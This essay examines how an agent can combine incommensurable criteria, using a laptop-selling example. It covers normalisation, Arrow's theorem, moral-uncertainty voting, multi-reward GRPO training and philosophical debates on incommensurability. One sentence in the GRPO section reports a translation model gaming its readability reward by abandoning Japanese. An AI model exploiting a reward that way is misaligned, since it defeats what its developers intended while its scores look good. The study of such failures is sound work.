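Each action ranks first on one scale, although the laptop, the buyers and the forecasts stay the same. Disclose ranks above Silent when the scale runs to more than about 143 points, and Repair ranks above Disclose when it runs to more than 1,750.

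The weights on money and reputation set the exchange rate between them. When the rating is out of 100, equal weights mean that the seller would give up $1 for one rating point. When the rating is out of 1,000, the seller would give up $1 for a tenth of the old point, or $10 for a whole one. Out of 10,000, the seller would give up $100 for it. Weights of 0.3 for reputation and 0.7 for money therefore don't establish how important each is unless the designer also specifies how many points make up the reputation scale and whether the money is in dollars or cents.

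If the weights have units, changing the scale doesn't change the decision. A weight of $5 per point on a 100-point scale becomes 50 cents per point on a 1,000-point scale, so the totals stay at $190, $245 and $225. The seller still has to work out how many dollars a point is worth.

### Rescaling each column

Designers often try to avoid setting prices by rescaling every column to run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. On profit, Silent gets 1, Disclose gets 1/2 and Repair gets 0. In the same order, they get 0, 7/9 and 1 on the rating, and 0, 6/7 and 1 on the chance of keeping the partner. Disclose has the highest total, about 2.13. The marketplace can now display ratings out of any number without changing the result.

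But suppose the seller discovers a fourth option, Fraud, in which it takes payment for a much better laptop and ships the faulty one. Fraud earns $500, lowers the seller's rating by 30 points and certainly loses the partner.

| Action | Three options | With Fraud added |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| Disclose | 2.13 | 1.97 |
| Repair | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Fraud | | 1.00 |

Fraud ranks last, but including it changes the choice from Disclose to Repair. It widens the range of the profit column from $80 to $480, so the $40 difference between Disclose and Repair shrinks from half the range to a twelfth. The ranges of the other two columns also widen, but by less. In effect, considering an option it won't choose raises the value the seller puts on a rating point from $8.89 to $14.55.

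The rescaling also ignores the size of the stakes. If the three profits had been $60.02, $60.01 and $60.00, they would still have become 1, 1/2 and 0, and the seller would have given a two-cent difference the same weight as it gave the $80 difference.

Fixing the ends of each scale in advance stops new options from changing how the existing ones rank, but the choice of ends then determines how much a dollar of profit counts against a point on the other two scales. If profit runs from $0 to $500 and the other two scales from 0 to 100, Disclose beats Repair by 1.83 to 1.82. If the profit scale runs to $1,000 instead, Repair wins by 1.80 to 1.77.

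### Multiplying the scores

The agent could instead multiply the three scores. Changing a unit multiplies every option's product by the same amount, so it can't change their ranking. Economists use this property in a rule called Nash welfare, which multiplies different people's payoffs. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) gives an example that measures how much selfish play harms the group. Rescaling one player's payoffs changes the result if the measure adds the players' payoffs, but not if it multiplies them.

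Multiplication requires a true zero, however, because ratios depend on where counting starts. The seller can't use the changes in its rating, since Silent's −6 would make the product negative. It could use the final ratings of 74, 81 and 83. Or, if the marketplace closes accounts that fall to 70, the seller could count only the points above 70, which are 4, 11 and 13. Money raises a similar question, even though it has a true zero. A seller with $1,000 in savings might reasonably count everything it will own after the sale, not just the profit.

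| Action | Rating counted from 0 | Rating counted from 70 | Rating from 0, savings included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 4,440 | 240 | 48,840 |
| Disclose | 4,374 | 594 | 77,274 |
| Repair | 1,577 | 247 | 80,427 |

Again each action wins once. With multiplication, the result no longer depends on the choice of units, but it does depend on where we put each scale's zero. That choice is easier to overlook because nobody has to write down a weight.

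### Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

An agent might give up on amounts and use only the order of the options on each criterion, which no change of scale can disturb. Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the twentieth century that this runs into a different difficulty. His theorem is about combining voters' rankings of candidates or policies, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, criteria can take the place of the voters. If there are at least three options, no procedure for turning the criteria's rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

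- It works for every combination of rankings that the criteria might give.
- It always produces a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every criterion puts one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single criterion is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail whatever the others say.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how the criteria order those two.

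Majority voting, which prefers whichever of two actions ranks higher on most criteria, shows the source of the problem. In the laptop table, profit ranks the actions Silent, Disclose, Repair, while the rating and the partner both rank them Repair, Disclose, Silent. Repair therefore beats each of the others by two criteria to one. But in another sale, profit might rank them Silent, Disclose, Repair, the rating Disclose, Repair, Silent, and the partner Repair, Silent, Disclose. Then Silent beats Disclose, Disclose beats Repair, and Repair beats Silent, each by two to one, so there is no best action.

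Majority voting produces no cycle in the laptop table because the options lie on a line, from the least spent on honesty to the most, and each criterion ranks options lower the further they are from its top choice. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with preferences like these and an odd number of voters, majority voting always produces a consistent ranking. This helps an agent only if its criteria reliably rank options this way. Majority voting can also count some of the same goodwill twice, since the rating and the partner count as separate votes.

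The philosopher Susan Hurley objected in the 1980s to applying the theorem to moral criteria. A voter might rank the same options in any order, but a moral criterion's ranking of them is fixed, so she saw no reason to demand a procedure that works for every combination of rankings. That seems right for honesty, which never ranks Silent above Disclose. It seems less persuasive for the laptop seller's forecasts, because the designer has to choose the procedure before knowing the forecasts. Arrow required a procedure to handle any rankings for the same reason.

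Other escapes use more information than rankings contain. The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to include the strength of preferences and found that this helps only if strengths can be compared between voters. Similarly, learning that going from 74 to 80 is worth twice as much as going from 80 to 84 would not help the seller if neither step could be compared with a sum of money. When such comparisons are possible, the agent can add the scores. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) credits Roberts, and d'Aspremont and Gevers, with working out which rules for combining scores each degree of comparability allows.

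A common set of grades can also be enough. If the agent grades every option on each criterion as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, it can rank the options by their middle grade and meet all of Arrow's conditions, suitably reworded for grades. But "good" must mean the same on every criterion. For the laptop, somebody would have to decide whether a $60 profit is as good as a rating of 81. If the thresholds for the grades can differ widely between criteria, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies.

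### Building a common scale from choices

Such a scale can be built from an agent's choices between whole packages alone, without market prices. Gérard Debreu in 1960, and Duncan Luce and John Tukey in 1964, proved that this works under certain conditions. The method is called conjoint measurement because it measures two or more things jointly, by trading them against each other. In their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed a practical procedure for questioning decision-makers about such trade-offs.

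Suppose a designer puts such questions to the laptop seller, holding constant the chance that the partner stays. The designer first asks what profit with a rating of 80 would be as good as $20 with a rating of 84, and the seller answers $40. The designer then asks the same question about $40 with a rating of 84, and the seller answers $65. When the designer asks about $65, the seller answers $100. The steps from $20 to $40, from $40 to $65 and from $65 to $100 must all be worth the same to the seller, because each makes up for the same four rating points.

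The designer can now turn the questions round and use the step from $20 to $40 to mark out equal steps in the rating, and then in the partner's chance of staying. With invented answers, the result might be:

| Steps above the lowest level | Profit | Rating | Chance of keeping the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | 74 | 60% |
| 1 | $40 | 77 | 70% |
| 2 | $65 | 80 | 82% |
| 3 | $100 | 84 | 95% |

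Silent scores 3 steps for its profit and nothing else. Values between rows are scored in proportion, so Disclose gets 1.8 steps for $60, 2.25 for a rating of 81 and about 2.6 for a 90% chance, for a total of about 6.7. Repair scores 0 + 2.75 + 3 = 5.75. If the marketplace moves to ratings out of 1,000, the steps move to 740, 770, 800 and 840, and the totals don't change. Steps provide a common unit and allow later dollars to matter less than earlier ones, which a fixed price per point does not.

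This works only if the seller's answers are consistent with one another. The table implies that $65 with a rating of 77 is as good as $20 with a rating of 84, since each adds up to three steps. If the seller disagrees, its preferences can't be the sum of a profit score and a rating score. The proofs also require that the seller can rank every pair of packages consistently, that it can always find a matching amount, and that no criterion is infinitely more important than another. For example, a seller that would not deceive a buyer for any sum of money could not put deception and money on the same scale.

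The assumption most likely to fail is independence, which requires that the trade-off between any two criteria not depend on the level of the third. A seller might give up little profit for a better rating if it is certain to keep its regular partner, but a lot if it is about to lose that partner and will soon depend on strangers. The designer would then do better to combine the rating and the partner into one criterion, such as expected future income, before asking about trade-offs.

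Adding utilities under risk requires a stronger form of independence. Suppose one coin toss gives either a good profit with a good rating or a bad profit with a bad rating. A second gives either a good profit with a bad rating or a bad profit with a good rating. Both offer an even chance of a good profit and an even chance of a good rating, so an agent that adds separate utilities for profit and rating must be indifferent between them. Many people would prefer the second toss because it can't produce a bad profit and a bad rating together. Keeney and Raiffa describe a formula with multiplied terms for such preferences, if the preferences meet other independence conditions.

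### Giving moral theories an equal say

The same difficulty arises when an agent is unsure which moral theory is right. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, studied agents that divide their confidence between utilitarianism, which counts harms however they come about, and a deontological theory, which counts only harms that the agent causes. If an agent multiplies each theory's scores by its confidence in that theory and adds the results, but one theory's scores are in "utils" and the other's are in "micro-utils", the second theory gets a million times too much influence. The theories' utility functions don't determine a common scale, because each is an interval scale, and any positive rescaling of it represents the same preferences.

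Ecoffet and Lehman therefore looked for procedures that give each theory influence in proportion to the agent's confidence in it, whatever the scale of its scores. The first was Nash voting, in which a separate sub-agent represents each theory and casts votes for or against the available actions from a limited budget. They tested it on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards fewer. When there was only one decision to make, each sub-agent used its whole budget on its favourite action, however little it stood to gain. As a result, the agent followed the theory it had more confidence in, whether the trolley threatened two people or many.

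Nash voting also missed compromises. In one version of the trolley problem, the agent could push one man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism favoured the push and strongly opposed doing nothing if many people were in danger. The deontological theory favoured doing nothing and rated the push four times as bad as the diversion. The diversion was tolerable under both theories, but the agent never chose it, apart from small training artefacts.

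Their second procedure, variance voting, prevents tactical voting. It subtracts each theory's average score from its scores and divides the results by the scores' standard deviation. The standard deviation is averaged over the situations the agent meets, so a theory still has more influence when its scores for the available options differ more than usual. With this procedure, the agent did choose the diversion when its confidence was split fairly evenly between the theories.

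Variance voting has the same weakness as the 0-to-1 rescaling. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button that would harm a great many people. It was the worst option under both theories and the agent never pressed it, but with the button available, the agent often let the trolley run on where it had previously diverted it. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose there are always ten people on the main track and one on the side track. Without the button, the agent diverts the trolley if it has more than 50% confidence in utilitarianism. The button scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the deontological theory, while everything else scores between −10 and 0. The button therefore stretches the utilitarian scale much more, so the agent needs more than 77% confidence in utilitarianism to divert the trolley.

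The laptop seller would make the same mistake. When each column is divided by its standard deviation, Disclose beats Repair by 0.97 to 0.59 among the original three options, but adding Fraud to the list makes Repair beat Disclose by 0.95 to 0.87. An agent could ignore the doomsday button because another action is better on both theories, but it couldn't exclude Fraud for that reason, because Fraud makes the most money.

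Ecoffet and Lehman acknowledge that their procedures assume the theories can't share a scale. If a common scale exists but is hard to find, they suggest asking human experts for scores, or inferring the scale from what the experts would do in various situations, much as Keeney and Raiffa do with their questions.

### Several rewards in the training of a language model

Companies now routinely meet this problem when they train language models by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly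 training encourages or discourages it. When there are several rewards, such as one for accuracy and one for brevity, developers commonly add them together before calculating the advantage.

The reward that varies most then dominates. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 5 and 1, the advantage has a correlation of 0.98 with the first and 0.20 with the second. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese at all, but its English output still scored 0.99 out of 1 for readability. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them gave both equal influence. An AI judge preferred the resulting model's translations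 to the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% after ordinary GRPO.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) normalise each reward in the same way and then rescale the total across a larger batch of prompts. They point out that ordinary GRPO also loses information. Suppose a model writes two answers, and the first earns nothing. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one reward or two. Normalising the rewards separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second earns both. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a small model trained with GDPO got 29.4% right, against 23.1% with GRPO, and exceeded the length limit less often. The model had got 29.8% right before training, so the benefit of GDPO was shorter answers with almost no loss of accuracy.

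Dividing by the spread can make a tiny difference count as much as a large one, as in the two-cent example. If seven of eight answers earn the same reward and one earns more, its advantage is 2.65 whether its reward is higher by 0.01 or by 2. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), on training models to write fast programs for graphics chips, reports that small differences amplified in this way made training collapse, and that leaving out the division solved the problem. But when Liu and colleagues left the division out of ordinary GRPO in a task about using software tools, the model got the required format right 0% of the time, compared with 76% with the division.

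Normalising can even undo a priority that the designer set deliberately. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) considers agents that receive a small extra reward for predicting what will happen next. When every attempt at the task fails, only the extra reward varies, and dividing by the spread cancels the small coefficient meant to keep it minor. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues more broadly that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, so conflicting aims can still interfere with one another.

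*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the designer's weighted sum of rewards and changes only the number it is divided by. The method uses the correlations between the rewards to calculate this divisor, so that a reward with large numbers doesn't dominate it. The divisor is the same for every answer in a group, so the order of the answers still follows the chosen weights. On coding tests the method beat GDPO at all four model sizes, with an average pass rate of 51.5% against 48.9% for the largest. All seven rewards ran from 0 to 1, so the weights had clear units to begin with. The result therefore gives less reason to trust the method when rewards have unrelated scales, as they do in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), which uses GDPO-style normalisation for that reason.

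Another response is to use only the order of the scores. The reward models that stand in for human judgement learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, so the order of their scores is more reliable than the sizes. *GOPO* (2026) replaces the scores with ranks and reports faster improvement than GRPO. This avoids the choice of scale when there is only one reward, but a designer with several rewards would have to combine several rankings, and Arrow's conditions would apply again.

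Even when every reward is on the same scale, the weights may not produce the intended priorities. Liu and colleagues rewarded a larger model for correct answers and for staying within a length limit, then reduced the weight on length. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model broke the limit, and a clear effect appeared only at 0.25. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, so the model learned to keep them short almost regardless of the weight.

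Giving the length reward only to answers that were also correct worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A designer training a selling agent could do the same by rewarding profit only on sales where the buyer knew about the fault before paying. The agent would then get no extra reward from Silent's $100, and the designer would not have to put a dollar value on honesty.

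## What if two options have no common measure at all?

The methods for building a common scale assume that when the laptop seller compares any two packages of profit, rating and partner, either one is better or the two are equally good. Many philosophers think that some pairs of options fit neither description. If they are right, some pairs have no correct score, and better units or more questions won't produce one.

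### Three claims about money and reputation

Suppose the agent now sells the laptop for an owner, so the profit, the rating and the partner all belong to the owner. The owner values a good name partly for its own sake. When the agent asks what a rating point is worth, the owner finds any figure from $10 to $20 reasonable. With the partner's trade still worth $200, the totals are:

| Action | $10 a point | $15 a point | $20 a point |
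|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | $160 | $130 | $100 |
| Disclose | $250 | $255 | $260 |
| Disclose, earning $1 more | $251 | $256 | $261 |
| Repair | $240 | $255 | $270 |

Someone who says money and reputation can't be compared might mean only that nobody knows the exchange rate. The right price might be $13, and more evidence or reflection might reveal it. A stronger claim is that no precise rate exists, so $13 is no more correct than $12 or $18. Many options are still easy to rank. For example, Disclose beats Silent at every price in the range, so the owner can choose between them without settling on a price.

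The strongest claim is that some options can't be ranked. Disclose is worth $10 more than Repair at the lowest price in the range and $10 less at the highest. If no price in the range is better justified than the others, perhaps neither action is better, but they aren't equally good either. Two such options are called incommensurable, though the philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, reserves that word for things that no single unit can measure.

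Incommensurability, as used here, holds between options, not between values such as money and reputation. Chang points out that no unit measures both justice and mercy, yet a state's policy of proportional punishment clearly does more for its legitimacy than one traffic warden's decision to let a driver off. Similarly, money and reputation differ in kind throughout the laptop table, but the owner can easily rank Disclose above Silent.

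### The small improvement argument

The usual argument for incommensurable options comes from an example that Joseph Raz made famous in the 1980s. A person could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it the better one. But a small rise in the lawyer's salary doesn't seem to do that. So the careers are not equally good, and since neither is better, they are incommensurable.

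The same test works on the laptop. Suppose the owner ranks neither Disclose nor Repair higher, and the agent then finds a buyer who will pay $1 more, raising Disclose from $60 to $61. Disclose is now certainly better than it was, but the owner may still not rank it above Repair. If so, the owner did not regard the original two options as equal.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Duncan Luce published a version of this argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

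However, the argument shows only that the owner doesn't judge either action to be better, or the two to be equal. It also depends on the premise that these judgements are correct, and philosophers disagree about whether they are.

### Ignorance or vagueness?

Perhaps one action is better, but the owner can't tell which. Philosophers call this view epistemicism. It requires no new relation between options, and it explains why the extra dollar doesn't help the owner choose. Two sealed crates have definite weights, but if they feel about equally heavy, nobody can find out which is heavier by dropping a coin into one. This kind of uncertainty is certainly part of the difficulty with the laptop, since the partner's 90% and 95% chances of staying are only forecasts.

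But ignorance of the facts doesn't seem to explain every hard choice. A student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who needed him. Wang (2026) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the choice would have stayed hard even if the student could have predicted exactly what each option would achieve. An epistemicist can reply that the student still wouldn't know the correct weights to give his country and his mother. But that doesn't explain what makes one exact set of weights correct if someone who knew all the other facts couldn't find it.

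On another view, the difficulty comes from the word "better". Some men are clearly bald, some clearly are not, and others are borderline cases even if we count their hairs. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome argues that "better" has borderline cases too. He uses a theory on which a vague word has many permissible exact meanings, and a claim is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. If each price from $10 to $20 gives one exact meaning of "better for the owner", Disclose is definitely better than Silent, but neither definitely better nor definitely worse than Repair.

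Broome once argued that if "better" is vague, options cannot be truly incommensurable. Suppose there were a range of profits at which Disclose was definitely neither better than Repair, nor worse, nor equal. Since "better" is vague, the top of that range would be blurred. At some profit, Disclose would definitely not be worse than Repair, but it would be unclear whether it was better. Broome's "collapsing principle" held that this is enough to make Disclose better, so it could not be unclear. The range therefore could not have the blurred edge that vagueness requires, and so could not exist.

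The collapsing principle turned out to have exceptions. Luke Elson describes a traveller whose only preference about size is for large countries over countries that aren't large. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. For this traveller, Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination than France, while France may or may not be better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better. But France would then have to be definitely large, and it is a borderline case. Broome accepts the counterexample, though he thinks the preference is contrived, and Elson defends the vagueness view without the principle.

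Broome now relies partly on a puzzle about choosing twice. On the first day, Sartre's student can travel to Britain fairly safely, but he chooses to stay. The next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it, which is definitely worse than the safe journey he turned down. If staying was truly neither better nor worse than either journey, each choice was permissible, and it is hard to say where he went wrong. On the vagueness view, one of his choices was definitely wrong, though it is indefinite which. Because the safe journey is better than the dangerous one, on every exact meaning of "better" either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous journey.

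The main objection is that vagueness seems too easy to fix. A barber who needs to know which customers count as bald can pick a number of hairs without doing anything wrong. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that people may tighten a vague concept arbitrarily, but that the way the options compare in a hard choice never permits them to settle it by flipping a coin. This fits Sartre's student better than the laptop case, where a coin seems a fine way to choose between Disclose and Repair.

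### A fourth relation, or no gap at all

Chang's explanation is that the options are on a par, which she considers a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. She imagines someone who recognises only better and worse. Given two identical bowls of ice cream, this person would overlook that they are equally good and conclude that they can't be compared. She thinks the rest of us may have overlooked parity in the same way.

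The thought experiment shows that a fourth relation is conceivable. To show that it exists, Chang uses what she calls the chaining argument. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their fields are so different that it would be odd to call the two men equally creative. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and so comparable with him. She thinks that one small difference of a single kind can't make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

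For the laptop, the series could lower the profit from Disclose one dollar at a time. At $20, Disclose earns no more than Repair and does worse on the rating and the partner, so it is clearly worse. If a one-dollar change can't make comparable options incomparable, Disclose is still comparable with Repair at $21, at $22, and so on up to $60. Together with the small improvement argument, this would mean the two are on a par.

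The trouble is that Disclose is worse than Repair at $20 but, on Chang's view, no longer worse at $60. Somewhere between those amounts, adding a single dollar must stop Disclose from being worse, unless the boundary is vague. If one dollar can do that, it is unclear why one dollar couldn't also make the options incomparable. If the boundary is vague, vagueness may explain the whole case without a fourth relation.

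Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, go further and argue that incommensurable options are impossible. Their evidence is how people reason with comparative words. Anyone told that "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" would conclude that Kyle's is better. If the papers could be incommensurable, Taylor's could fail to be as good as Kyle's without Kyle's being better. The same inference seems valid for "funnier", "healthier" and even invented words.

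Dorr and colleagues also start from the principle that a good career is better than one that isn't good. If legal and musical careers were incommensurable over a wide range, some good legal career would be incommensurable with a musical career that fell just short of good, which the principle rules out. A defender of incommensurability could reply that it never holds between a good career and one that isn't good. But the same reasoning applies to "very good" and "extremely good", so incommensurability would have to fit into a series of oddly narrow bands. Dorr and colleagues conclude that the apparent cases are actually cases of vagueness, like that of a man with thinning hair, whom people call "not bald, but not not bald either" without meaning to contradict themselves.

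This view relies heavily on habits of speech to answer a question about value. It also implies that there is always one correct way to weigh a lawyer's life against a musician's, even if it is indefinite which way is correct. Dorr and colleagues think this is no harder to believe than other consequences of vagueness. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) rejects the arguments that start from good and not-good things.

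In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl draw similar conclusions about preference and choice. A programmer can still write a ranking that leaves some pairs out, whatever the grammar of "better" allows. Vagueness seems the simplest explanation of the laptop case, since the owner's range of prices has no sharp ends. But a designer can mostly leave the dispute open, because all sides accept that a person who knows two options well may rank neither higher, even after a dollar is added to one.

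### Can a machine find a choice hard?

Wang argues that current AI agents can't identify incommensurable options, and that even if they could, they could only choose between them arbitrarily.

An agent that maximises a weighted sum gives every option one number, so it can never treat two options as unequal without ranking one higher. At $15 a point, for example, Disclose and Repair both score $255, and one more dollar for Disclose breaks the tie. An extra dollar would break a tie under any weights that give money some value.

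Other programs list the undominated options. An option is undominated if no other option is at least as good on every scale and better on at least one. Silent, Disclose and Repair are all undominated, so the list doesn't show that choosing between Silent and Disclose is easy while choosing between Disclose and Repair is hard. Adding a dollar to Disclose doesn't change the list, and it wouldn't change the list even if the owner considered Disclose and Repair exactly equal. Wang gives the example of two bundles of fruit, one with three apples and four oranges and the other with one apple and seven oranges. Both are undominated whether a shopper is indifferent between them or finds them incommensurable, because the list depends only on what the bundles contain and not on the shopper's preferences.

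Language models are a less clear case, because they readily describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang argues that a model asked to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona is predicting what a decision-maker would write, and has nothing to gain or lose from the wine or the architecture. Wang applies the same argument to models that act on their own. The argument is less convincing for an agent like Muse, which, whatever went on inside it, accepted a real offer for a real keyboard.

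Wang also argues that, even if language models make decisions, no study has shown that they can identify incommensurable options. Economic studies of their choices assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Studies of dilemmas look for conflicts between principles, but principles conflict whenever each option is better in some respect, even if the pair is easy to rank. A model might also give two answers nearly equal probability because the options are equal or because it lacks information, so near-equal probabilities do not show that it has identified incommensurable options. If a researcher added a dollar to one option and the model still split its choices evenly, that would count against exact equality, but a model that ignored small sums would give the same result.

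Wang suggests using an ensemble, a group of scoring models that each use a different acceptable set of weights. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If every model scores two options equally, the agent is indifferent. If the models rank the options differently, the agent labels the choice as hard. The three price columns of the laptop table form a small ensemble. Silent scores lowest in all three, but the order of Disclose and Repair varies, even when Disclose earns $1 more. If Disclose earned $11 more, it would score highest in every column.

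Wang has not built such a system, and somebody would have to choose the range of weights. A range of $10 to $20 may be as hard to defend as exactly $15. Several scores together can represent a hard choice that a single score can't, even though every member of the ensemble is an ordinary optimiser. This suggests that the obstacle is narrower than Wang implies by calling AI agents "optimisers". Broome uses the same calculation for vague words, with exact meanings in place of scoring models, so an engineer could build the ensemble without deciding who is right about incommensurability.

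Wang distinguishes labelling a choice as hard from resolving it, which means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, as Sartre's student might have done by deciding what kind of person to be. To do this, an agent would have to revise its own objectives. Current systems that revise their objectives follow procedures that people designed to serve human purposes, and Wang leaves open whether people should give agents more freedom than this. An agent that can change its objectives could drift away from its owner's aims and become harder to understand, and people may want to keep some decisions about values for themselves. But an agent may face choices where it has no time to ask a person and a random pick would be wrong. Wang also argues that people could hold an agent accountable for a hard choice only if it had resolved the choice itself.

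### Handing the choice to a person

Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and leave them to people. She reasons that if a machine makes choices for people and shares their values, it should find the same choices hard. In her view, a coin flip would be allowed if the options were merely uncertain, incomparable or vague, but a human has to decide when they are on a par.

Wang objects that Chang doesn't say what kind of AI she means and ignores language models' ability to discuss hard choices. People have long let ordinary computer programs decide things without requiring them to find any choice hard, so Wang thinks Chang needs to explain why AI should be different. Wang adds that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be useless and dangerous. Wang also sees nothing wrong with flipping a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona.

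Chang's argument depends on parity being different from vagueness. If Broome is right, Chang's reason for forbidding the coin flip disappears. But a simpler reason to involve a person is that the laptop's owner will live with the result and may have a view.

An agent can also involve people without handing them every hard choice. Wang describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States. They identified the undominated policies and left the choice among them to policymakers. Once policymakers adopt a policy, it ranks the patients for each new liver automatically. The laptop's owner could similarly tell the agent in advance to repair any fault that costs less than $50 to fix, and the agent could then decide quickly without asking.

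### If the agent has to act anyway

The agent has to sell the laptop. For a single sale with nobody to consult, it doesn't matter whether Disclose and Repair are equal or incommensurable. Either choice is acceptable in both cases, so the agent may as well flip a coin.

The difference matters when the agent can ask. Suppose the buyer will pay $2 less if the agent takes an hour to consult the owner. If the owner considers Disclose and Repair exactly equal, the agent would give up $2 for nothing. If the owner hasn't settled on a price between $10 and $20, asking might lead the owner to settle on $20, and choosing Disclose without asking would then have been a $10 mistake. What the agent should ask also depends on why the choice is hard. If the agent lacks facts, it should ask for them, such as how much the partner usually buys, but if the options are incommensurable, it should ask what the owner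 cares about.

An agent that lacks relevant facts may do well to wait for them. For example, news that the partner's trade is worth $500 would favour Repair even at $10 a point. If the agent already has the facts and only the weights are undecided, waiting for news is pointless. Haggling for one more dollar would settle a choice between equal options, but it would not settle this one.

The difference matters most for what the agent learns. Suppose it picks Repair by flipping a coin and records this as the owner's preference. Repair is better only if a rating point is worth more than $15, so the agent now assumes a point is worth more than that. Later, without asking, it spends $28 on faster shipping to gain two rating points, because it values them at more than $30. The owner, who still considers $10 a reasonable price for a point, might have kept the money. Wang warns that training on people's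 choices can cause the same mistake on a larger scale. A record that someone went to Lisbon doesn't show whether they preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it after long thought.

Even when the owner makes the choice, the agent needs to know whether the owner committed to the option or drifted into it, a distinction Broome credits to Chang. An owner who chooses Repair out of a commitment to a spotless record gives the agent a reason to weigh reputation more heavily in future sales, while an owner who drifts into Repair settles only this sale. Broome agrees that an earlier choice between incommensurate options need not constrain the next one. But an agent that ignores all its earlier choices could, like the student on the dangerous route, end up with something plainly worse than an option it had already turned down, unless its rule for acting on incomplete preferences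 prevents this.

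## Which decision rules work when the scales do not fit together?

Even if a rating point has no correct price, the laptop agent has to choose an action, so it needs a decision rule that works with what it knows. Some rules require an exact exchange rate between every pair of scales, while others require only the order of the options on each scale. Each of the three actions ranks first under at least one rule that a sensible designer might pick.

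### Weighted sums and the middle option

If a rating point is priced at $5 and the partner's trade at $200, Disclose has the highest weighted sum, at $245. At other prices, Silent or Repair comes out highest, so a weighted sum is reliable only when the prices are accurate.

Some reasonable options can never win under a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose an agent scores three options on two scales as (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). If the first scale has weight w and the second has 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so one of the extreme options always totals at least 5 and the middle option never wins. On a graph, the middle option lies below the straight line that joins the other two.

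Disclose avoids this problem because it is better than the midpoint between Silent and Repair, which would be a profit of $60, a loss of 1.5 rating points and a 77.5% chance of keeping the partner. If Disclose earned $60 but lost 2 rating points and had only a 75% chance of keeping the partner, it would still be undominated, but no weights would select it.

Whether this is a fault depends on how often the agent chooses. An agent that faces the same choice every week can alternate between (10, 0) and (0, 10), which averages 5 on each scale and is better than always taking (4, 4). An agent that chooses only once gets a zero on one scale if it takes (10, 0) or (0, 10). If a zero would be a disaster, it should take (4, 4).

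One rule picks the option whose lowest score is highest. Like a weighted sum, it needs a common scale, because it compares scores from different scales. The equal-value steps that the designer built from the seller's answers provide one. Disclose's lowest score is 1.8 steps, while Silent and Repair each score zero on something, so the rule picks Disclose. It would still pick Disclose if Silent's profit were a hundred times higher, because it ignores everything except each option's lowest score.

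### Putting one value first

An agent can avoid exchange rates by ranking the scales. Under strict priority, it compares the options on the most important scale and uses the next scale only to break ties. It picks Silent if money comes first, and Repair if the rating or the partner comes first. It never picks Disclose, because Disclose is not the best on any scale.

No two actions in the laptop table tie on any scale, so the agent decides by the scale it ranks first and ignores the other two. With money first, it would choose Silent even if Silent earned only one cent more than Disclose.

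Treating small differences as ties can make the agent's preferences go round in a circle. Suppose money comes first, but the agent counts profits within $50 of each other as equal and then goes by the rating. Disclose beats Silent, because their profits are $40 apart and Disclose has the better rating. Repair beats Disclose for the same reason. But Silent beats Repair, because it earns $80 more.

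Anyone who can offer the agent these trades can charge it for switching. It pays $1 to move from Silent to Disclose, $1 to move to Repair and $1 to move back to Silent. It has then lost $3 to end up where it started, and it will accept the same trades again. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

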